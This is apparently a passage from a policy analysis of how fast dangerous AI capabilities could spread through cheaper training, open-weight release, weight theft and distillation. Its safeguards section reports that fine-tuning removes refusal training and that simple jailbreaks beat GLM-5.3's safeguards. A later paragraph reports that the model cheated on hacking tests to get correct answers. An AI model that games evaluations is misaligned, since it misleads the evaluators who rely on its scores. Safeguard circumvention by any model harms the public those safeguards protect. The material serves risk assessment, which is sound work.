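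In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu show that estimates for image recognition can also differ about tenfold depending on whether the target level of performance is easy or hard to reach. Old methods can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so newer ones seem to save little. For a hard target, the old methods might need an almost unlimited amount.

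*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and others, also gives a figure of 3×, but for the cost of running models. It measures the price of getting a given benchmark score, using only open models so that changes in sellers' profit margins don't distort the comparison, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes most of this trend to companies distilling ever better large models into small ones. The match with the 2024 figure for pre-training is therefore a coincidence and doesn't confirm either figure.

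| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Compute for pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× (1.5–64×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a given ability, from trends among the best models | about 6× (1–50×) |
| MIRI | Least compute to match an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) to about 60× (weighted average) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models at a given score | about 3× |
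| Epoch AI | Overall judgement, including later training stages | about 10× (2–50×) |

Epoch's post gives 10× as a very rough guess, but argues that a gain of several times a year is likely because different methods support it and individual cases fit. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of between 2× and 5× a year.

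### What the rates mean in dollars

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run. The table shows how long it would take before someone else could match the result for less money, counting only efficiency gains and assuming each rate stays constant.

| Yearly gain | Years until $1 million | Years until $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 2.2 |

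Cheaper hardware shortens the wait from 4.2 years to 3.4 at the slow rate of 3× a year, but makes almost no difference at 60×. Most individuals couldn't afford a million dollars, but a rich cult or a criminal organization could. Millions of people could pay $10,000. If compute were the only obstacle, the number of capable groups could then be as large as in the worst rows of the earlier calculation.

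The right-hand column is much less certain than the middle one. It depends on a ten-thousandfold gain on one fixed ability, while MIRI's data cover less than three years. The first savings may also be the easiest, especially when the original developer was in a hurry and gave little thought to cost.

Higher running costs can partly offset the saving on training. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it produces far more text and costs more to run. The extra expense may hardly matter to someone who needs a few hundred good answers, but it would matter to someone who wanted to keep thousands of copies working for months.

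### Gains that depend on scale

A small developer may not get the same gains as a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small transformers with modern components swapped for older ones and measured how much more compute each swap required. Most of the newer components reduced compute by less than half. The separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, multiply to 21.7×, but the improvements together gave only 7.9×. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could account for less than 100×.

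In training runs with LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating these results to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend value for notable models' training budgets in 2023, gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between network size and data, both of which help larger training runs more. For a tiny training run, the gain over the whole period might be only 20×, less than the improvement in hardware.

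An estimate that uses old methods as its baseline can show progress where there is none. Suppose developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then invented nothing, but kept training larger models. Measured against the LSTM, their efficiency would have risen every year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But someone copying a 2025 model would have saved nothing, because the original and the copy would both be transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* puts the other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 at less than 10× in total, or about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, it would take more than 17 years for the cost of a $100 million training run to fall to $1 million.

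This objection applies more to the historical 3× figure than to MIRI's figures. Almost all models from 2023 to 2025 were already transformers, so the switch from the LSTM can't explain why later ones needed so much less compute. Gundlach and colleagues also tested networks of at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, and had to extrapolate by several orders of magnitude. They did not test better data or the later stages of training. Epoch points out in its post that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

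Some improvements work at small scale. Josephson and his colleagues combined three of them on a scaled-down GPT-2 and found a gain of about 3.5×. But their review of the literature suggests the largest gains, 10 to 50×, appear only with a lot of compute. A small group trying to reproduce a frontier model with a hundredth of the original budget might have to do without the methods that made the original possible.

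### Benchmarks and missing costs

All the benchmark-based estimates assume that two models with the same score have the same ability. Developers can tune models to popular tests, and they have had more opportunity to do this with newer models, so some of the apparent saving may come from test preparation. Epoch's author thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. The problem could be worse for dangerous work. A cheap model might match an expensive one on biology exam questions but be much worse at working out why an experiment failed.

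Catching up can also depend on someone else's spending. If a follower trains on a stronger model's outputs, the follower's compute bill reflects the low cost of copying an ability and is a poor guide to the cost of building it from nothing. A group that wanted an ability no existing model had would have to pay much more. This difference in cost offers little protection once a capable model is available to copy, though it gives developers a reason to restrict who can copy from theirs.

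The price of a final training run doesn't cover most of the work that precedes it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 2.788 million processor-hours for the final run of its V3 model, while Meta used 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest Llama 3.1 model. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, DeepSeek's run would cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries, data, failed runs and the experiments that led to the design. Experiments can be expensive because small ones mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Data can be expensive too, and Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on it.

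The ratio of a whole project's cost to the cost of its final training run varies, and developers rarely publish enough to calculate it. If the project cost ten times as much as the run and all its costs fell at the same rate, the project would reach $1 million only about two years after the run did if costs fell 3× a year, or 1.3 years after if they fell 6× a year. But salaries don't fall threefold a year, so labour would become a larger share of the cost unless AI did the work.

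A follower may avoid some of these costs. Nanochat was trained for $73, the price of three hours on rented chips, because other people had already developed the transformer, filtered the training data and published both. Someone following a published recipe pays mainly for the training run, without the failed attempts that the first developer had to fund. A group without the recipe, or without anyone who can tell why training has gone wrong, would face costs much closer to the first developer's.

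### A projection for a model that matches human scientists

A 2025 online essay on the proliferation of AI estimates when different groups could afford to train a model that can give expert advice in every scientific field. Its author estimates that training would take at most 10^35 FLOP (arithmetic operations) with 2023 methods, about ten billion times as much as GPT-4. He projects that a leading laboratory could afford the training run in the early 2030s, and that it would cost a few million dollars by the end of that decade. If he is right, small groups could train such a model themselves in well under twenty years, even if nobody released one.

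The 10^35 figure comes from the Direct Approach, a method that Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI published in 2023. It is based on a thought experiment in which a judge has to decide whether a scientist or a model wrote a text. The better the model imitates scientists, the more text the judge needs. Similarly, a coin with a tenth of the bias takes about a hundred times as many flips to tell from a fair one. The method uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that predicts how a model's errors shrink as its size and data grow. This gives the amount of compute needed to train a model that could write something as long as a scientific paper before the judge could reliably tell the difference.

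Several inputs are guesses. Epoch polled its own staff on how much text a judge would need and how much slower a human judge is than a perfect one, and it calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective number in the model. The scaling law comes from models trained on internet text, so it may be a poor guide to scientific reasoning. Writing a paper that looks real also differs from doing the research, because a model could describe an experiment convincingly without being able to predict the result. The estimate may also be too high. Epoch calls it a soft upper bound because there may be much more efficient ways to automate reasoning than imitating people's writing.

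The essay's prices don't follow from a training run of 10^35 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes in its forecasting model that a dollar bought 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023, so the run would have cost $250 quadrillion that year, more than 2,000 times the world's yearly output. In the essay, a dollar buys about three times as much compute each year, counting better algorithms as extra compute. At that rate, the run would still cost about $13 trillion in 2032 and $6 billion in 2039.

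The dates do make sense if training requires less compute. Because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, Epoch moves its estimates part of the way towards 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest runs in 2023. If it does this on a logarithmic scale, as seems likely, 10^35 becomes about 10^32. The run would then cost about $18 billion in 2032 and $8 million in 2039, very close to the essay's projections. So the essay's timetable seems to depend on a compute requirement several hundred times smaller than the one it presents.

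It also depends on improvement continuing for 16 years. The essay's author expects total gains to level off at about 250× for hardware and 10,000× for algorithms. If these limits hold as stated, even the smaller run will always cost more than $100 million. In Epoch's model, however, the 250× covers only gains from specialized chip design, which come on top of general progress in chips, so the essay may describe the limit too broadly. Either way, training the model for only millions of dollars would require both the lower estimate of compute and very long-lasting progress.

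Epoch's own forecast using the method was very uncertain. With default settings, its model gave a median date of 2029 for AI that transforms the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and a one-in-ten chance that such AI would arrive in 2084 or later. Epoch warned that this was a simple extrapolation, not its authors' overall view.

### Whether there is a floor

Nobody knows the minimum compute that AGI requires. The Direct Approach estimates an amount that would be enough, which might be more than the minimum. A human scientist becomes an expert after reading a tiny fraction of the text that a language model trains on. This suggests that much better ways of learning are possible, but doesn't show how much compute they would need on a chip.

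Epoch's forecasting model includes a limit on how far algorithms could ever improve on those of 2023, which its staff estimated in another internal poll. The middle estimate is about 160,000×, but the 80 per cent range runs from under 200× to about a trillion. If training would take 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, then at 2023 hardware prices it would cost about $2 trillion with the smallest improvement in that range and a few hundred dollars with the largest.

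*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* predicts that a future kind of AI, different from language models, will need very little compute to go from an untrained network to AGI. Nobody has found such a method yet, and the history of language models can't settle whether the prediction is right. If it is, what today's leading companies spend is a poor guide to what AGI will eventually cost. *The Closing Window* considers the case in which one consumer graphics processor is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and concludes that governments could probably no longer restrain AI by controlling compute.

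## How finished models spread: open release, theft and distillation

Training costs only limit groups that have to train a model themselves. If one of a thousand groups spent $1 million to reproduce a model and then shared the finished file, the other 999 could have the same model without training anything. A single release, leak or theft can therefore give as many groups access to a model as years of falling training costs would. In the earlier worked example, raising the number of capable groups from a thousand to a million turned a 1 per cent risk into a near certainty, and a popular download could cause that increase very quickly.

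The spread of a model also depends on its least careful owner. If ten companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 per cent chance per year of publishing or losing the weights, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 65 per cent. With three companies it is 27 per cent. These figures assume that the companies act independently, but in reality, once one of them has published a model, the others have less reason to guard similar ones.

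Once a model's weights have spread, nobody can recall them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model at any time but can't close a published one. A website can delete the file, but copies remain on the machines of people who downloaded it, and the same is true after a leak. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without getting the weights.

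### What a downloader receives

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer usually publishes the weights with a licence but keeps back the training data and the software that produced the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term "open-source" because outsiders can't reproduce the model from scratch without them.

Someone planning an attack would have little need for the training data, because the weights contain the model's abilities. With the weights and suitable hardware, an attacker can run the model in private, train it further on any material, connect it to other software and give copies to others. Licences often forbid harmful uses, but they would not deter a group planning mass murder. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence.

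Users of a closed model send questions to the developer's servers and never receive the model file. The developer can watch for suspicious use, block an answer, ban an account, fix a weakness for all users at once or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options.

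### Removing safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training is built into the weights. They also run separate programs on their servers to screen questions and answers, but someone who downloads the model doesn't have to use those. The main remaining obstacle is the refusal training, which a user with the weights can often remove with a small amount of further training.

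AISI and Tse and colleagues agree on this. Tse's framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. The agreement is notable because Z.ai has a commercial interest in open release seeming safe. Tse and colleagues write that methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge often fail in the same way. They also cite evidence that larger models have a wider gap between what they will do with and without safeguards. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model for an ordinary purpose.

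An attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's June 2026 model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so the result shows that the safeguards were weak but not that the answers were useful.

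In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison deserves some caution. Tse and colleagues say that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security firms and then more widely through its own servers, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. Such a delay gives defenders some time, but doesn't restrict what people can do with the weights afterwards.

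Removing hazardous material from the training data is a more durable safeguard, because nobody can reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist later tampering far better than models that developers try to make safe after training, and do just as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing information, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. Filtering may also protect less as models improve, since an AGI might be able to work out much of what its developers removed.

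### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The best models are usually closed, so new abilities tend to appear in open-weight models later. This delay, called the open-weight lag, affects how soon small groups could get a dangerous ability through open release. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months.

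These estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day of the period, Epoch finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and Epoch averages the daily lags.

The estimated lag depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly". The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. Under its generous test, an open-weight model has caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. If the open-weight model's main score has to be higher, the average lag for 2026 grows from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini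 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

In July 2026, AISI estimated from tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro that open models lag by 4 to 7 months in cyberattack skills. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking, so its lag on this test was more than seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

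Estimates for individual models vary more. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber skills. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI had earlier put V4-Pro about eight months behind overall. A report from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

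The newest figures don't show the gap between open-weight and closed models narrowing steadily. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on cyber skills, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. According to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka analyzed models up to December 2026 and found that most major open-weight models were two to six months behind when their weights were released.

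| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | General ability, DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
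| Barry | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Head Topics, on Raschka's analysis | General ability on the day of release | 2 to 6 months |

Raschka's figures are low partly because they measure the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out, when it is shortest. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched the score of a Claude model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten it, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and a newer Claude model had widened the gap in scores. Epoch's daily average includes the days between open-weight releases, when the lag grows.

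An open-weight model can be dangerous even if it is behind the best closed model. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates that GLM-5.2 matched the overall score of a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model by then scored much higher. If a fixed level of ability is enough for an attack, the important date is when open-weight models reach that level. On these figures, they would probably reach it less than a year after the first closed model, provided that somebody still chooses to publish the weights. That isn't certain, since Meta, which published several generations of Llama, did not release the weights of its 2026 model Muse Spark.

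### Why equal scores may not mean equal danger

In CAISI's tests, the gap between GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the benchmark. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, they scored 42 and 78 per cent respectively. Epoch AI warns that its own figures may understate how far open-weight models lag, since these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because they are tuned more heavily to public ones.

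Models can also get high scores by cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3's hacking skills and found that it had cheated to get some of its correct answers. The model did succeed in some multistage attacks, so it had real hacking ability, but a raw score would overstate it.

The lag may also be longer than it looks because companies don't always release their best models, and a benchmark index can only include models that outsiders have been able to test widely enough. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own.

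A model's general ability can also be a poor guide to its dangerous abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a widely used general index, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. But in a joint preliminary test that month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the most recent leading models on cyber tasks, including developing working attacks.

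In a test by the Israeli company A Security, however, two open-weight models matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws that the testers had planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The testers built the applications for the test, so no model could have memorized the answers. But A Security supplied the system that organized the search, and the test included none of Anthropic's models. Open-weight models may have caught up with closed ones in finding common flaws while remaining well behind in longer and more difficult attacks.

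None of the lag figures measures the ability to help with a biological weapon. GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on graduate-level science questions, close to the best closed models' 91 to 96 per cent, but those questions are multiple-choice. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

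### Who can use an open-weight model

Anyone can download a published model, but running the largest ones requires expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the most advanced open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, who have the computing power and expertise to run and modify them. @IT describes Kimi K3 as too large to run locally in practice.

Small groups can get around part of this problem because others can do the difficult work for them. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result, after which an ordinary user only has to download it. Some companies also run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access, so customers don't need to own the hardware. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, an attempt at its simulated network attack cost about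 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models in its comparison.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics processors matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that continued up to AGI, people who can afford servers would get a new ability first, and people with a good home computer would get it perhaps a year later.

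### Leaks and theft

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the internet forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating, and by mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. One person, out of the many with access, was enough to make the model available to everyone. LLaMA was well below the best models of the time, and the leak caused no known catastrophe.

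A theft from a leading company could be worse because it would remove the open-weight lag. The thief would have the newest model, perhaps before its official release, without the programs that screen questions and answers on the company's servers. The file's size offers little protection. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second home connection could copy in less than two days.

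*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and others for the research institute RAND, sets out five levels of security. Each level would probably stop a particular kind of attacker and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Approximate resources for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | A professional hacker who takes an easy opportunity | $10,000 and several weeks |
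| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies | $10 million and a year |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable state agencies | $1 billion and several years |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for easy nukes. A company at level 3 should be able to keep its weights from nearly all terrorists and criminals, but a determined state could still steal them. Level 5 would require much more investment over several years.

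Companies disclose little about which security level they meet. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced measures aimed at non-state attackers, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These measures did not cover the most sophisticated insiders, so they fell short of a full level 3. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems that hold its models. A former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working on his own ventures in China. Neither case involved weights, but both show that outsiders and employees can take valuable secrets from leading AI companies.

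A state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it private. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft and give the state's enemies the same advantage. The state would probably also want to keep a weapon of mass destruction away from groups that might use it at home. If it did keep the model private, the theft would give access to another powerful actor but not to small groups.

However, states can lose the secrets they hold. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the US National Security Agency. About a month later, the WannaCry attack used one of them to infect more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. An agency that copied a company's model would need security strong enough to keep it from being stolen again.

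Criminals would steal a model for money. Anyone who bought the weights could resell them, so the price would fall quickly. A careful thief might therefore keep the weights and sell access to the model, which small groups could use for as long as the seller stayed in business. A thief might instead demand a ransom from the company and publish the weights if it refused. Criminals are less likely than a state to succeed in stealing a model, but if they did succeed, the model would be more likely to reach many users.

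### Distillation

Distillation reproduces a model's abilities without copying its file. In the original technique, a "student" model is trained to match the probabilities that the existing "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it produces, so a competitor collects a large number of questions and the model's answers, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The competitor still needs a reasonably good model to start with.

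The results of distillation depend on what the copier asks the original model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and others trained open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the copies were about as good as the original, but more careful tests showed that they had mainly learned its confident style and had barely improved on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

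Later work was more successful because reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its model R1, most of them worked solutions. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by trial and error, without R1's examples, and that version solved 47 per cent.

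In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation accounts for their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Anthropic can see the traffic on its own servers but not what its competitors did with the answers, so it has better evidence of the copying than of how much it helped.

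The amount of data involved suggests that distillation supplemented training rather than replacing it. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Developers use such examples late in training, when a small amount of good material can make a large difference. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, so it is hard to credit Claude with much of DeepSeek's success.

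Distillation may also transfer general skill better than dangerous skill. A closed model that refuses to build cyberattacks gives a copier few examples to learn from. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much worse at building attacks than its general ability would imply. This guess is plausible because Anthropic has accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, of distillation, but the model may have fallen short for other reasons. If the copied model has enough general ability, the copier can train it in the missing skills.

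Companies have begun to make copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and developers increasingly obscure the written working from which a student model would learn most. The article says that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this, and gives an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if distillation becomes much harder. Chip restrictions could lengthen the lag at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which measure had worked.

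Companies have little legal protection. It is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, so developers instead complain that their terms of service were violated, according to @IT. In July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation by Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions. Sanctions might deter a company that wants foreign customers, but would have less effect on a group that operates in secret.

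A small group can afford some distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, could follow instructions but was far less capable than the OpenAI model. Matching a leading model requires a much stronger starting model, millions of well-chosen questions and staff who know how to use the answers. For now, only rich competitors have these resources, but several of them, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish their weights. If a company distils a closed model and then releases its own, everyone who downloads that release benefits from the copying, including groups that could not have done the distillation themselves.

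## What concentrated computing power prevents and what it only delays

Someone who downloads a published model still needs chips to run it, and a group that wants to train its own model needs many more. A few companies own most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the developers with the most computing power usually reach new capabilities first. This dependence on scarce chips is the strongest evidence from AI against an easy-nukes outcome, because Bostrom's hypothetical glass bomb required nothing scarce.

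### Who owns the chips

AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Google designed most of its chips itself, as Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) points out, so Nvidia's sales figures alone understate Google's share.

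Few countries have much of this hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites older estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. It also cites a study that found public cloud companies offering AI processors in only 30 countries.

However, the owners of the chips often rent them to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had under 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. The rest included chips that Google and Meta use for their own models and for choosing advertisements, and chips that cloud companies rent to thousands of other customers. The 71 per cent figure therefore shows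 who could turn a customer away, but is a poor measure of how many people can use AI.

The computing power outside the five companies has grown even though its share of the total has shrunk. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. At that rate, it grew about eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025, and the part outside the five companies grew about sixfold while its share fell from 37 to 29 per cent. If training efficiency also improves threefold each year, the fraction of the world's chips needed to reach a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year. A capability that takes a tenth of the world's chips to reach today would take a ten-thousandth of them in three years. But growth may be slowing. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every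 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5× a year since 2024.

Epoch AI's ownership estimates leave out smuggled chips. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about seven months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, a tiny share of the world's stock. But it is several times the number in the earlier example, where 1,100 chips could reproduce a 10,000-chip training run two years later. The smugglers had money and trade contacts that few terrorist groups have.

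### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models two effects of everyone getting more from each dollar spent on training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Large investors benefit from this too, so they can keep improving their models while others catch up to their earlier ones.

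Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability takes 5,000 chips for three months. One organization owns 1,000 chips and another owns 100. Better methods and hardware then raise the productivity of every chip by a factor of ten, and later by another factor of ten.

| | Chips needed for the capability | Larger owner (1,000 chips) | Smaller owner (100 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,000 | Can't train it | Can't train it |
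| After one tenfold gain | 500 | Can train it | Can't train it |
| After two tenfold gains | 50 | Can train a far better model | Can train it |

After the first gain, the smaller owner can do everything the larger one could do at the start. The larger owner still has ten times as much compute, and will keep that advantage if neither buys more chips. But after the second gain, both have the dangerous capability.

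The delay between the leader and the follower depends on the ratio of their budgets. If the leader spends R times as much as the follower, and each dollar buys both of them g times as much as it did the year before, the follower arrives ln R / ln g years later (ln is the natural logarithm). If g is 3.9, the earlier figure for slow algorithmic progress plus cheaper hardware, a tenfold difference in budget gives a delay of 1.7 years. A 100,000-fold difference, such as between $10 billion and $100,000, gives a delay of about 8.5 years.

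Leaders are also spending more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Higher spending lets a leader reach a capability sooner but doesn't delay the date when a follower with a fixed budget can train it, so the gap between them grows. If leaders' budgets quadruple every year and followers' budgets stay the same, each year adds about another year to the time followers need to match the newest model. Many years could then pass between the first AGI and the first one that a small group could train for itself.

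That pace is hard to sustain. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories may take a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, after which their supply could grow only as fast as chip production. Companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Secrecy could lengthen the delay. Pilz and colleagues observe that OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. If followers learned only enough of the leaders' methods to gain 2× a year instead of 3.9×, closing a 100,000-fold gap would take almost 17 years. Open release and distillation shorten the delay, and they explain why open-weight models are now months rather than years behind the best closed ones.

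Some dangerous models may never need much computing power to train. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which took only about 10^20 operations to train. At the 2023 price that Epoch AI assumes in its forecasting model, that much computation costs about $250. The data and expertise behind AlphaFold cost far more, but a shortage of chips would not stop anyone from training a specialized biological model of that size.

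### Diminishing returns

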